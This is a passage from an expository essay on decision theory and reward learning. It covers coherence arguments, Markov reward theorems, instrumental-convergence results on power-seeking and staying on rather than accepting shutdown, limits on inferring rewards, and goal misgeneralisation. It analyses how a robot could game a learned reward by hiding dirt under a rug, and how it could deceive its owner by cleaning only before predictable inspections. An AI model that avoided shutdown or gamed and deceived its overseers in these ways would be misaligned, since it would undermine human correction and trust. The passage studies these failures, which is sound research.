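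The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms rule out some behaviour only if we fix the list of outcomes before observing any choices. Someone who can add outcomes after seeing each choice can always find a utility function that fits.

### States of the world or whole histories

Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, asks which set of outcomes would make the coherence argument informative. He points out that the axioms concern hypothetical preferences at a single moment, while predictions about AI concern what a system does over time. To connect them, we have to decide what counts as an outcome, and he considers two possibilities.

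If an agent cares about world-trajectories, which are complete histories of the universe, no series of choices can be incoherent. A traveller who pays to go round in a circle, like the one in Omohundro's taxi example, may prefer histories that contain a round trip.

The other possibility is that the agent cares about world-states, which are snapshots of the universe at one instant. Each state has a fixed value, and the agent always chooses the action with the highest expected total value from then on. The traveller then looks incoherent because they paid to return to the same state. These values resemble a Markov reward because they do not depend on how the agent reached the state.

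One of Ngo's two main objections to using world-states is that they exclude reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. A snapshot of the world can't show whether the author has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be lost or false. Someone who wants to play a whole song has a similar goal, since playing the last note while falsely remembering having played the rest would not satisfy them.

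He also observes that nobody ever returns to exactly the same state. A traveller comes back from a round trip older and with new memories, so the trip leads to a new outcome. No coherence theorem rules out an agent that cares about such differences, or about the pattern of static on a television. In everyday life we ignore them, so we call someone inconsistent if they refuse an ice cream and accept the same offer a second later, even though they now remember refusing and may care about that memory.

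The claim that advanced AI will look coherent is therefore informative only if we describe outcomes by the features that people consider important. Ngo would rather predict behaviour from how goal-directed a system is than from formal coherence, even though judging goal-directedness is subjective. He later added a note that he was no longer confident his two definitions were useful, though he stood by the general argument. His examples don't depend on the exact definitions, because they require only that a reasonable goal may concern the past and that an agent may care about small differences.

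### Whether anyone meant such utilities

One reply is that supporters of the coherence argument never meant utility functions like the twitching robot's. Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky could not have meant utilities over whole trajectories, because Yudkowsky treats circular travel as a mistake. On this reading, the argument concerns agents that already care about ordinary outcomes, such as how much money they have or where they are.

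This reply makes the argument informative by adding the premise that sufficiently capable agents will care about states instead of trajectories. Ngo knows of no compelling argument for that premise, and he thinks people are better described as caring about trajectories. Defenders can answer that developers grade systems on results, so training should remove any habit of paying to return to the state they started in. That may well be true, but it is a prediction about the effects of training, and its truth doesn't depend on the representation theorems.

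Grace accepts that coherence rules out no behaviour, but points out that it could still make some behaviours more likely than others. Similarly, a loaded die can land on any face, but knowing how it is loaded helps someone predict the result.

Shah's construction seems to rule this out, because a property that every possible policy has can't make one policy more likely than another. Grace answers that coherence also depends on what happens inside the agent. She describes two parked cars with a couple in each. One couple are enjoying sitting there, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple settle their argument.

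Her example for AI is an assistant that agrees to a gym membership for its user at $5 a week. It then upgrades to $7 a week, which adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and can only go in the evenings, so can't attend the morning classes. Some utility function ranks this series of purchases above every other. But if the assistant's internal workings make it favour better gym access and more money for the user, and it weighs them inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change, even if an outsider could defend its choices. Its makers also have a reason to change it, and it may lose out to more consistent competitors.

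Grace guesses that such changes usually make a system more goal-directed. If an agent trades a red ball for anywhere from ten to fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on a rate of twelve than to develop an unrelated desire. Trading at a single rate wastes less, so the agent gets more of what it already wanted.

This is a good answer to anyone who concludes from Shah's argument that coherence cannot matter. But it applies only to systems that have something like preferences apart from their behaviour, and only when the system can notice and repair conflicts between those preferences or its makers do so. Grace accepts that someone could deliberately build a coherent agent with no goals in the ordinary sense. She also says nobody knows how strong the pressure towards coherence is, and notes that people still make the Allais choices after hundreds of thousands of years.

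### The trade-off between expressing goals and predicting behaviour

A reward that can depend on more facts can express more goals, so we learn less from knowing that a suitable reward exists.

The robot in the XOR task can sweep or mop in the hallway and in the kitchen, so it has four policies that choose by room alone. There are 24 ways to rank these policies without ties, and a Markov reward can produce 8 of them. Under a Markov reward, a policy's value is the sum of one value for its action in the hallway and another for its action in the kitchen. Any of the four policies can come first, but the policy that does the opposite in both rooms must then come last. The other two can go in either order, which gives 4 × 2 = 8 rankings. If the reward in the kitchen can also depend on what the robot did in the hallway, all 24 rankings are possible.

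The claim that the robot's preferences have a Markov reward over these two rooms therefore excludes two thirds of the 24 rankings, and two observations could refute it. Suppose engineers set the robot's task in the kitchen and let it choose its task in the hallway. When they make it mop the kitchen, it spends some battery to be allowed to sweep the hallway, and when they make it sweep the kitchen, it does the same to be allowed to mop the hallway. These are the preferences of the XOR task's owner, so no Markov reward fits them. An observer can keep the claim by adding the robot's memory of the hallway to the state, but the claim then excludes none of the rankings.

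*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) includes software that does this sort of calculation for larger cases. Given an environment and a set of policies, the software finds every ranking that some Markov reward can represent.

Watching a robot follow one policy is a much weaker test, because for any policy that takes one fixed action in each state, there is a Markov reward that makes it optimal. Behaviour that varies within a state is more informative. Suppose a coffee machine in an endless task makes one cup and then stops, although its state is the same before and after. With a fixed discount, this can be optimal for a Markov reward only if making a cup and not making one are equally good in that state, so the reward is consistent with the machine stopping but doesn't explain why it stops.

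When rewards can depend on a finite memory, it is again easy to find one that explains the behaviour but hard to determine which one is correct. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies such rewards, called reward machines. Several machines can make the same policy optimal, and the paper defines a minimal one as having the fewest memory states among those that lead to the same behaviour. Preferring the smallest machine makes the explanation more specific, but it assumes that simple rewards are better explanations.

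Bales thinks the coherence argument needs a constraint of this kind, and he suggests two possible sources. If developers build advanced AI using descendants of today's methods, studying today's systems may show what its utility function will be like. Advanced AI may also be more likely to have a simple utility function, since simple ones take less computation. He adds that we must constrain the agent's beliefs as well, because a robot that drives off the top of the stairs might want to fall, or it might want to clean and believe that the floor continues.

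These constraints are plausible, but they remove much of the argument's appeal, which was that it seemed to give predictions about advanced AI from almost no assumptions. Bales concludes that we have to know a good deal about such systems before we can learn anything from the argument.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

People most often look to the theory for predictions about power. Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as surviving and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in most Markov decision processes, optimal policies tend to seek power for most reward functions.

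A claim about "most" reward functions requires a way of weighting them. Suppose a robot can accept shutdown, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and then choose any of three others. If we draw a reward for each of the four outcomes independently from the same continuous distribution, each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward, so staying on is best three quarters of the time.

Now suppose we keep the robot and the house the same but describe shutdown in more detail. The robot can go to the dock, the hallway or the kitchen before it switches off, which gives three distinguishable histories. If we draw a separate reward for each history, three of the six outcomes involve shutdown, so shutdown is best half the time.

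If chance decides where the robot switches off, the value of shutdown is the average of three rewards, which is less likely to be very high than a single reward. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, shutdown is worth more than all three other outcomes only a sixth of the time.

| Description of shutdown | How often shutdown is best |
|---|---|
| One outcome | 1/4 |
| Three histories, and the robot chooses | 1/2 |
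| Three histories, and chance chooses | 1/6 |
| Three histories that always have equal rewards | 1/4 |

The last row reflects the sensible objection that hardly any goal depends on where a robot is when it switches off. If we give the three histories the same reward, the figure returns to the original one quarter. But the objection is a claim about which goals an AI system is likely to have. Every figure in the table comes from a claim of this kind, not from the fact that a reward exists.

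A random reward over a short list of states can favour staying on, because a working robot can usually reach more of those states. But a random utility over every distinguishable history need not favour it. Suppose shutdown only disconnects the motors, and the program goes on issuing one of two commands at each of three further steps. There are then eight possible command records with the motors on and eight with them off. If each of the sixteen has its own random utility and the robot knows how the house will respond, staying on and shutting down are each best half the time.

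### When power-seeking is the default

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to establish instrumental convergence with as few assumptions about goals as possible. He considers agents that maximise expected utility over a finite list of at least three outcomes, although he doubts that pressure to avoid exploitation will produce such agents. He then imagines drawing an agent's utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no range of utilities, and has zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent.

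Tarsney measures an agent's power by the lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. He proves four results about a choice between two situations, X and Y.

| Comparison of X and Y | What the random agent does |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Chooses X more often than Y |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and every slight variation on each | Chooses X with probability 1 |
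| X offers every lottery that Y offers after we relabel the outcomes | Chooses X at least as often as Y |
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and every slight variation on each, after we relabel the outcomes | Chooses X more often than Y |

The result in the second row is certain because, whatever the agent's favourite lottery in Y is, the agent can move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one in X. It would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get into X.

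On this account, survival usually counts as gaining power. An agent that no longer exists can bring about only one lottery. If it could have produced the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing, then surviving keeps that option and adds others. Tarsney admits that this is slightly idealised. The argument also assumes that the outcomes do not distinguish obeying a shutdown command from sitting idle, but someone who cares whether a robot obeys would distinguish them.

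The third row matches the count for the vacuum cleaner. When there is one outcome after shutdown and three after staying on, we can relabel the shutdown outcome as one of the others, so a random agent stays on at least as often as it shuts down. When the robot can choose among three shutdown histories, the relabelling works in both directions, so the two options are equally likely. Treating all outcomes on a given list alike is a modest assumption, but the result still depends on how we drew up the list.

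Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict the choices of every such random agent. In a four-outcome version of his example, one option lets the agent rule out an outcome of its choice, leaving each of the other three with a probability of one in three. The second option lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving each of the other three at one in six.

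| Agent | Expected utility of eliminating one outcome | Expected utility of favouring one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please wants to avoid the single bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the best chance of the single good outcome. We can't say which option gives more useful power without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

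The uncertainty matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining almost complete control. If it could bring about any outcome with certainty, no alternative could be better for it, whatever its utility function. Tarsney concludes that most expected-utility maximisers in that position will be tempted to seek power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up too much in the attempt. In a world where many agents hold power and seeking more of it is risky, instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting what an AI system will do.

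An agent might also dislike seeking power in itself. Tarsney replies that if we know nothing about an agent's goals, we have no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. This is reasonable when the goals are unknown, but developers may train a system specifically to avoid seeking power. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems' goals will resemble random draws, and he allows that those goals may predictably make the systems uninterested in power.

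## Whether a reward that exists can be learned

If an owner's preferences satisfy all five axioms, some Markov reward represents them, but nobody has written it down yet. The reward's existence does not guarantee that a designer can give it to a robot, and there are four separate questions to consider.

- Existence: does any reward represent the goal?
- Construction: could someone compute the reward from the owner's complete preferences?
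- Recovery: could someone work it out from the evidence that people really supply, such as demonstrations and ratings?
- Tolerance: if the learned reward is slightly wrong, will the robot's behaviour be only slightly worse?

The Markov Reward Theorem settles existence, and its authors also describe an algorithm for construction. Recovery and tolerance need different mathematics.

### Building a reward from complete preferences

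The three-step algorithm of Bowling and colleagues asks the owner about only a few short histories: the empty history, each transition on its own, and each transition done twice in a row.

1. Sort these histories from worst to best by asking the owner to compare them in pairs.
2. For each history, find the gamble between the best and the worst that the owner finds exactly as good. The history's utility is the chance of the best outcome in that gamble, minus the same figure for the empty history.
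3. Set r(t) = u(t) and solve for the discount.

The discount comes from the theorem's equation, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Since the equation holds for every history h, we can choose h = t. This gives u(t·t) = u(t) + γ(t)u(t), and therefore

γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1.

In this example, the owner values cleaning the hallway (a) at 1 and cleaning the kitchen (b) at 3, with a discount of 0.5 for both, but nobody knows these numbers. Among the short histories, doing nothing is the worst and cleaning the kitchen twice is the best.

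| History | Chance of the best outcome at which the owner is indifferent |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| a | 2/9 |
| a·a | 1/3 |
| b | 2/3 |
| b·b | 1 |

These chances are already the utilities, because the figure for the empty history is 0. The rewards are r(a) = 2/9 and r(b) = 2/3, in the correct ratio of 1 to 3. The discounts are (1/3)/(2/9) − 1 = 0.5 for the hallway and 1/(2/3) − 1 = 0.5 for the kitchen. From these five histories, we can calculate the utility of every sequence of hallways and kitchens, however long.

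The formula for γ(t) divides by zero when a transition's own reward is 0. This is common. AlphaZero's reward, for example, is 0 at every move before the last. In such cases, γ(t) can be calculated by following the transition with something the owner cares about. If driving along the corridor (d) earns nothing, and the owner values the kitchen (b) at 3 but a drive followed by the kitchen at 2.7, then γ(d) = u(d·b)/u(b) = 0.9.

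The published search for the break-even gambles also needs a correction. It raises the chance of the worst history when it should lower that chance, and its steps don't shrink as it approaches the answer. Bisection, which halves the range of possible answers with each question, fixes both problems. Neither correction affects the theorem.

### What the algorithm needs from the owner

The algorithm assumes that the owner's answers satisfy the axioms, and its output may not show when they don't. The owner who values two passes over the hallway at 1.8 instead of 1.5 values the hallway followed by the kitchen at 2.5. The algorithm gives the hallway a discount of 0.8, so it values that sequence at 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4, and nothing in the output looks wrong. The error would be obvious for the office that wants exactly one cup of coffee, because the algorithm would compute a discount of −1.

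The answers also have to be precise. The correct answer from the owner is that a clean hallway is as good as a 22 per cent chance of two rounds of the kitchen and a 78 per cent chance of nothing. If the owner says 20 per cent instead, the calculated discount for the hallway is about 0.67, and if the owner says 24 per cent, it is about 0.39.

Bowling and colleagues call the algorithm efficient because its running time grows only slightly faster than the number of possible transitions. If the vacuum cleaner has a battery reading from 0 to 100, a dirt sensor that is on or off, and two actions, it has 404 possible transitions and 809 short histories. Sorting the histories takes about 7,000 comparisons, and finding each break-even chance to within one in a thousand takes about ten more questions per history, so the owner must answer about 15,000 questions.

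A language model has too many possible transitions for anyone to ask about each one. If an observation is a text of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹, possible observations, before we count the actions. A practical method has to generalise from judgements about a small sample, and the theorem gives no guarantee of how well that will work.

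### Different rewards that fit the same data

Designers usually have people's demonstrations, or their judgements about which of two runs is better. Inferring a reward from someone's behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out what each kind of data would leave undetermined about the reward, even with unlimited data. If two rewards would produce exactly the same data, more data can't distinguish them. Their setting is a finite Markov decision process with a known, fixed discount below 1, in which the reward R(s, a, s′) may depend on the state, the action and the next state.

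The best-known source of ambiguity is potential shaping. We choose any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, with 0 for states that end the task, and replace the reward with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Suppose a robot in the hallway can either go straight to its dock or go to the kitchen, clean it and then dock. The discount factor is 0.9, and we give the hallway a potential of 2 and the kitchen a potential of 20.

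| Move | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hallway to kitchen | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 20 − 2 = 16 |
| Kitchen to dock, after cleaning | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Hallway to dock | 5 | 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 |

With the original reward, the kitchen plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 and docking at once is worth 5. With the shaped reward, they are worth 16 − 0.9 × 10 = 7 and 3. Both values fall by 2, the potential of the hallway, so the gap is still 4. This always happens, because the robot gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses the same amount when it leaves, leaving only the starting state's potential. Someone who read the shaped rewards might conclude that the designer wanted the robot in the kitchen and objected to it finishing the job, even though the kitchen plan is the better one under both rewards.

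Demonstrations by a perfect expert narrow down the reward much less. A perfect expert would always take the kitchen plan, whether it beat the alternative by 4 or by 0.01. A demonstrator who makes mistakes can be more informative. A common model, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people choose by the same exp(βQ) rule as agents trained to vary their choices. If β is 0.5, someone facing our gap of 4 takes the kitchen plan about 88 per cent of the time. An observer who knows β can calculate the gap from this frequency, but still can't detect the shaping, because shaping doesn't change the gap.

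Demonstrations also can't show how a reward depends on the outcome of a chance event. Suppose a robot sweeping the top stair falls one time in ten, and the owner's reward is +2 if it stays up and −8 if it falls. The expected reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. A reward of +1 whether or not the robot falls has the same expectation, so it would lead to the same demonstrations, even though it doesn't penalize falling.

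The main results of Skalse and colleagues are as follows.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy that shows every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping, and shifts between next states that keep the expected reward |
| Choices between lotteries over complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, positive scale, and rewards the agent can never reach |
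| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | The same, except for scale |
| Noisy comparisons of all parts of runs | Only the rewards of impossible transitions |

The comparisons in the last two rows follow a Boltzmann model with a known β, so people make more mistakes when two runs are closer in value. Error-free comparisons would be less informative, because they give the order of the runs but not how much they differ in value. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noisy comparisons depends heavily on the mistakes having exactly the assumed pattern.

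### Why this agrees with the Markov Reward Theorem

According to the theorem, the reward is unique up to a positive scale factor. This is compatible with the result on potential shaping, even though shaping is not a change of scale, because the two results concern different sets of preferences.

The owner in the theorem ranks all finite histories, including those that stop halfway. In our example, a history in which the robot goes to the kitchen and stops is worth 0 under the original reward and 16 under the shaped one. Docking at once is worth 5 under the original reward and 3 under the shaped one, so the two rewards order these histories differently. Asking the owner which of the two histories they prefer would therefore be enough to tell the rewards apart. In general, the theorem sets r(t) equal to the utility of a history that contains only t, so a potential cannot be added to the reward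 without changing these utilities.

If the owner judges only complete runs, that question never comes up. This fits the results of Skalse and colleagues, who show that noisy comparisons of all parts of runs rule out potential shaping, while even a full set of choices between lotteries over complete runs does not. Those choices satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, so the ambiguity comes from what the owner compares and not from irrationality.

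Using short clips instead of complete runs helps only if the clips differ in the right ways, such as in length. If all the clips have the same length, subtracting 10 from every reward changes no comparison, because every clip loses the same amount. But complete runs can differ in length, so the same subtraction can change which run scores higher. In the example, the kitchen plan would fall from 9 to −10 and docking at once from 5 to −5, so a robot trained on the altered reward would skip the kitchen. Skalse and colleagues leave a general study of such length limits to future work.

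### When the exact reward does not matter

A defender of reward learning can reply that the robot doesn't need the owner's exact reward to behave well. In the example, the shaped reward makes it behave just as well as the original. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by counting ambiguity as harmless to an application if every reward that fits the data gives the same result there. They find that most kinds of data pass this test when the aim is to compute an optimal policy for the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception, because they give only a ranking, and choosing well under uncertainty requires more than that.

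Work on imitation supports the reply. In adversarial imitation learning, one algorithm searches for rewards that score an expert's behaviour above the learner's, and the learner then changes its behaviour to close the gap. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) measures the reward error by the difference in value between the expert's behaviour and the learner's, and does not require the learned reward to match the true one. That difference is what matters if the learner only has to do as well as the expert.

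This defence has two important limits. Training may not find the best policy, and then the ranking of the other policies matters, as Pitis pointed out about rewards with a fixed discount. Potential shaping preserves that ranking, but many rewards that fit an expert's optimal behaviour do not.

The environment may also change. Suppose the robot that learned about stairs moves to a house with polished stairs, where it falls half the time. The owner's reward for sweeping the top stair now averages 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 8 = −3, so the robot should stay away. But its learned reward is +1 whether it falls or not, so it keeps sweeping. Skalse and colleagues prove a much stronger result. If an action's outcomes have different probabilities in the new environment, then for any expected reward we choose for that action, some reward that fits the original demonstrations will produce it. The proof relies on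 rewards that may depend on the next state, as the owner's does here.

Evidence from both houses would help. If x is the reward for staying up and y the reward for falling, and we somehow knew the expected reward in each house, we would have 0.9x + 0.1y = 1 and 0.5x + 0.5y = −3, and the only solution is x = 2 and y = −8. Skalse and colleagues also show that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out some rewards that the other doesn't. But they find that most kinds leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so they suggest collecting data in several environments.

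How much of this matters also depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a reward that misdescribes a person's motives can be acceptable to an engineer who only wants to copy that person's behaviour, but not to someone who wants to understand what the person values.

### Wrong assumptions about how people choose

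All of these results assume that we know how the person's behaviour depends on their reward. In practice we have to guess, and the guess may be wrong.

Suppose someone never runs their vacuum cleaner on Sundays. They may value quiet more than a clean floor, or they may want a clean floor but keep forgetting. To explain the behaviour, we need both a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone never determines a unique pair of reward and planner.

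Watching the person in more situations doesn't help. For example, an agent that maximises R and one that minimises −R do exactly the same thing in every environment, although one wants what the other wants to avoid. Preferring the simpler explanation hardly helps either, since the two descriptions differ only by a couple of minus signs. Armstrong and Mindermann show more generally that a reasonable preference for simplicity can't separate the true pair from others that would lead to very bad results.

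They conclude that we need "normative" assumptions, which no observation can supply. We might assume, for example, that an owner who is annoyed by the dirt on Monday morning forgot to start the robot. The theorem shows that a designer who wants to learn a reward from behaviour must first decide what counts as a mistake. It doesn't show that inferring someone's goals is hopeless, since people make such assumptions about each other all the time.

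Most methods for inferring rewards assume that people choose optimally, or nearly so with random errors. Skalse and Abate find that the usual models of choice can be wrong in some ways without leading to false conclusions, but that even a slight error in the discount factor or in the description of the environment can badly distort the inferred reward.

A small error in the assumed discount can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose an owner is indifferent between a small job today and a big job in 100 days. An observer who assumes a daily discount of 0.99 will infer that the big job is worth 1/0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, small jobs. An observer who assumes 0.98 will infer about 7.5. People may not have a fixed discount. Much behavioural research suggests that they discount hyperbolically, and GPT-4o's answers fit the same pattern in the experiment by Mazeika and colleagues.

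An observer's mistakes about the environment have similar effects. If the owner steers the robot away from the top stair because it is slippery, an observer who doesn't know this may infer that the owner dislikes having the stair swept. An observer can also be wrong about which options the owner had. If the long cleaning programme is broken, we can't infer from the owner's choice of the short one which programme they prefer.

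More accurate models of human choice should reduce these errors. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward and better models reduced them. But Skalse and Abate think no model will ever be completely accurate, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so the practical question is how much harm the remaining error does.

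### Small errors in the reward and large losses

Researchers measure this harm as regret, the difference in expected true reward between the best policy and the one the system follows. A small error in the reward implies a small regret under some measures of error but not others.

Suppose the learned reward is never off by more than φ on any step. Over H steps, a policy's total learned reward can then be off by at most Hφ in either direction. The system picks the policy with the highest total learned reward. At worst, that total is too high by Hφ and the best policy's total is too low by Hφ, so the regret is at most 2Hφ. With φ = 0.01 and H = 100, the chosen policy earns at most 2 less true reward than the best one.

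*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) includes a similar bound on the difference between training and deployment in what the paper calls an agent's rational value risk. A reward error of at most φ adds H(H+1)φ to the bound, where H is the length of the run. This term grows roughly with the square of H, so even a small error can matter a lot in a long task.

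Designers cannot check a learned reward on every possible step, so they measure its average error on the data they have, which is a much weaker test. Suppose a robot's true reward is 1 for each step it spends cleaning and −1 for each step it spends pushing dirt under the rug. The learned reward is correct about cleaning but gives +2 for using the rug. If only one step in a thousand in the data involves the rug, the average error is 3/1,000, or 0.003. A robot that maximises the learned reward will push dirt under the rug at every step. Over 100 steps, its true reward will be −100, the lowest possible total, instead of the 100 it would have earned by cleaning.

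Requiring a lower average error does not solve the problem by itself. If the rug appeared in only one step in a million, the same mistake would produce an average error of 0.000003 and the same regret. But if the set of possible steps is fixed and every one appears in the data, a low enough average error guarantees low regret. For example, if the rarest step makes up a thousandth of the data, no error can be more than a thousand times the average. An average error of 0.00001 then means that no error exceeds 0.01 and the regret over 100 steps is at most 2. In an environment with 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible observations, the rarest ones are too rare for this guarantee to be useful.

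Theories of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on people's judgements, deal with this by making assumptions about coverage. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) uses a coverage coefficient in one of its proofs. The average squared error on the answers the best policy would give is at most this coefficient times the average squared error on the data. The error on the data shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons, but the bound can still be large if the coefficient is large.

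A learned reward can lead to losses even when the data cover the best policy well. In the rug example, cleaning is the best policy and the data cover it almost perfectly. The loss comes from a different policy, for which the learned reward is too high because the data contain so little of it. Designers can limit such losses by keeping the trained system close to the behaviour in the data, which is one purpose of the penalty for moving away from a reference model. If the robot may use the rug at most ten times as often as in the data, it uses the rug in 1 per cent of its steps and loses only 2 over 100 steps. The same limit would also stop it from adopting a good habit that was rare in the data.

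*Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) reaches a more optimistic result without requiring the learned reward to approach the true one. If the data cover the relevant features of the answers, the trained policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of feedback, so a hundred times as much feedback reduces it about tenfold. This is good evidence that limited feedback can be enough under favourable conditions. The paper warns that using such guarantees in safety-critical work, without allowing for a misspecified model, could lead people to underestimate alignment errors.

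The distance between two reward functions is also an unreliable measure of how differently they rank plans. The original and shaped rewards for the robot in the hallway differ by 16, 20 and 2 on its three moves, yet the same plan is best under both. Multiplying the original reward by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards that differ by at most 0.02 on any move but rank the plans in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate therefore recommend a family of measures called STARC metrics, which give both an upper and a lower bound on the worst-case regret. They prove that any other measure with this property agrees with theirs up to constant factors.

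A system trained on a correct reward may still not learn to pursue it. Suppose the owner gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot starts with the dirtiest room, and the dirtiest room is the kitchen in 999 of 1,000 training houses. A robot that always heads for the kitchen earns 0.999 on average in training, but nothing in new houses with clean kitchens. Researchers call this failure goal misgeneralisation.

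*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that training for the highest average reward permits such a policy, because training in practice finds only approximately optimal policies. The paper also proves that a policy can't fail in this way if its worst regret across environments is close enough to the minimum. The robot that heads for the kitchen has a regret of 1 in the one unusual house, however rare that house is, so minimising worst-case regret would rule out its policy. The designer still has to include a house where the kitchen is not the dirtiest room, which requires noticing beforehand that the two goals can require different actions.

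## Whether a specified reward is safe and is what designers intend

Even if a designer has learned the exact reward for a goal that satisfies all five axioms, the goal may still be terrible, because the reverse of any preference relation that satisfies the axioms also satisfies them.

To see this, take any such relation and reverse every comparison, so that whatever was better is now worse.

- Completeness and transitivity: every pair still has a ranking, and a chain of comparisons read backwards is still a chain.
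- Independence: if mixing A and B with C never changed their order before, it never changes the reversed order either.
- Continuity: a lottery that lay between two others still does, and the same mixture of the two is still exactly as good.
- Temporal γ-indifference: this axiom only requires indifference between certain lotteries. Reversing the preferences leaves every indifference as it was, so the axiom holds with the same γ.

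Multiplying the theorem's equation by −1 gives the reward for the reversed goal:

−u(t·h) = −r(t) + γ(t) × [−u(h)]

Reversing the vacuum cleaner's first reward gives −1 for each patch of dirt and +3 for a battery that dies away from the dock, so a robot that maximised the reversed reward would leave the floor dirty and run out of power before returning to the dock. Both goals satisfy the axioms, because any rewards with discounts between 0 and 1 produce preferences that do. Satisfying the axioms is therefore no evidence that a goal is safe.

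A robot can also end up pursuing a goal the designer didn't intend. The designer has to turn an intention into a ranking, which can cover only what the designer observes. Someone then has to write or learn the reward, and training has to make the robot pursue it. The theorem doesn't rule out errors at any of these points.

### From intention to preference

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that a ranking captures what people value. They criticise views they call preferentist, which hold that human values amount to preferences and that an aligned AI system is one that satisfies the preferences of one person or of many people together. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference leaves out the thinking that produced it.

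Suppose two owners both prefer a quiet evening to a clean floor, one because a baby is sleeping and the other because they want to hear the radio. A robot that has learned only this preference can't predict that the first owner will want the floor cleaned when the baby is away.

A defender of preferences can correctly reply that the two owners would rank some histories differently if the histories recorded who was at home. A complete ranking of detailed enough histories would reflect the baby's presence, but nobody states a complete ranking. A robot could fill in the missing comparisons if it understood why the owner wanted quiet, but not from the stated preference alone.

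Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable. An owner might want the robot to photograph a lodger's diary. This preference can satisfy every axiom, and a reward of +1 per page would represent it exactly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose instead to align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and to have everyone with a stake in the system negotiate those standards. A cleaner, for example, should not read a lodger's diary, whatever the owner wants. They think learned rewards suit narrow tasks in which people are willing to put their values on one scale. They also object to how developers pool ratings from many people. A rater who judges whether an answer is polite applies one norm, but the usual methods treat the rating as an overall preference.

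A standard of this kind could itself be expressed as a preference relation, for instance one that ranks evenings when the robot respected the lodger's privacy above otherwise identical evenings when it did not. So the proposal need not conflict with the representation theorems. It changes whose judgements the ranking should reflect and how people should settle them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that they do not aim to give a decisive argument for any one thesis. Their point about acceptability is the hardest to dispute, since the example of the reversed vacuum cleaner illustrates it using only the axioms.

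### From the world to what the designer observes

In the designer's version of the theorem, two histories that look the same to the designer must receive the same reward. Suppose the designer watches the living room only through a camera. One robot removes the dirt and another pushes it under the rug. If the camera records the same images in both cases, no reward of this kind can favour the robot that removes the dirt.

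This makes "do not deceive me" impossible to state in full. A perfect deception gives the owner exactly the same observations as honest work would, so the owner's ranking cannot distinguish the two.

In principle, a reward can express a goal about the dirt itself. Bowling and colleagues prove their theorem for any countable set of transitions, so we could define a transition as everything that happens in the room, including under the rug. If the owner's preferences over histories of these transitions satisfy the axioms, a reward for actually removing the dirt exists. But an owner who has only the camera can't tell when to give it.

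A reward can discourage deception only to the extent that the owner might discover it, so inspections help. Suppose that in ten minutes the robot can remove one patch of dirt or hide five, and it earns 1 for each patch that disappears from the picture. The owner looks under the rug after one session in a hundred and imposes a penalty P for any dirt found there. On average, hiding dirt earns 5 − P/100 and removing it earns 1, so any penalty above 400 makes honest cleaning the better choice. If the owner never looks, the penalty has no effect. If the robot can predict when the owner will look, it can clean before inspections and hide dirt the rest of the time.

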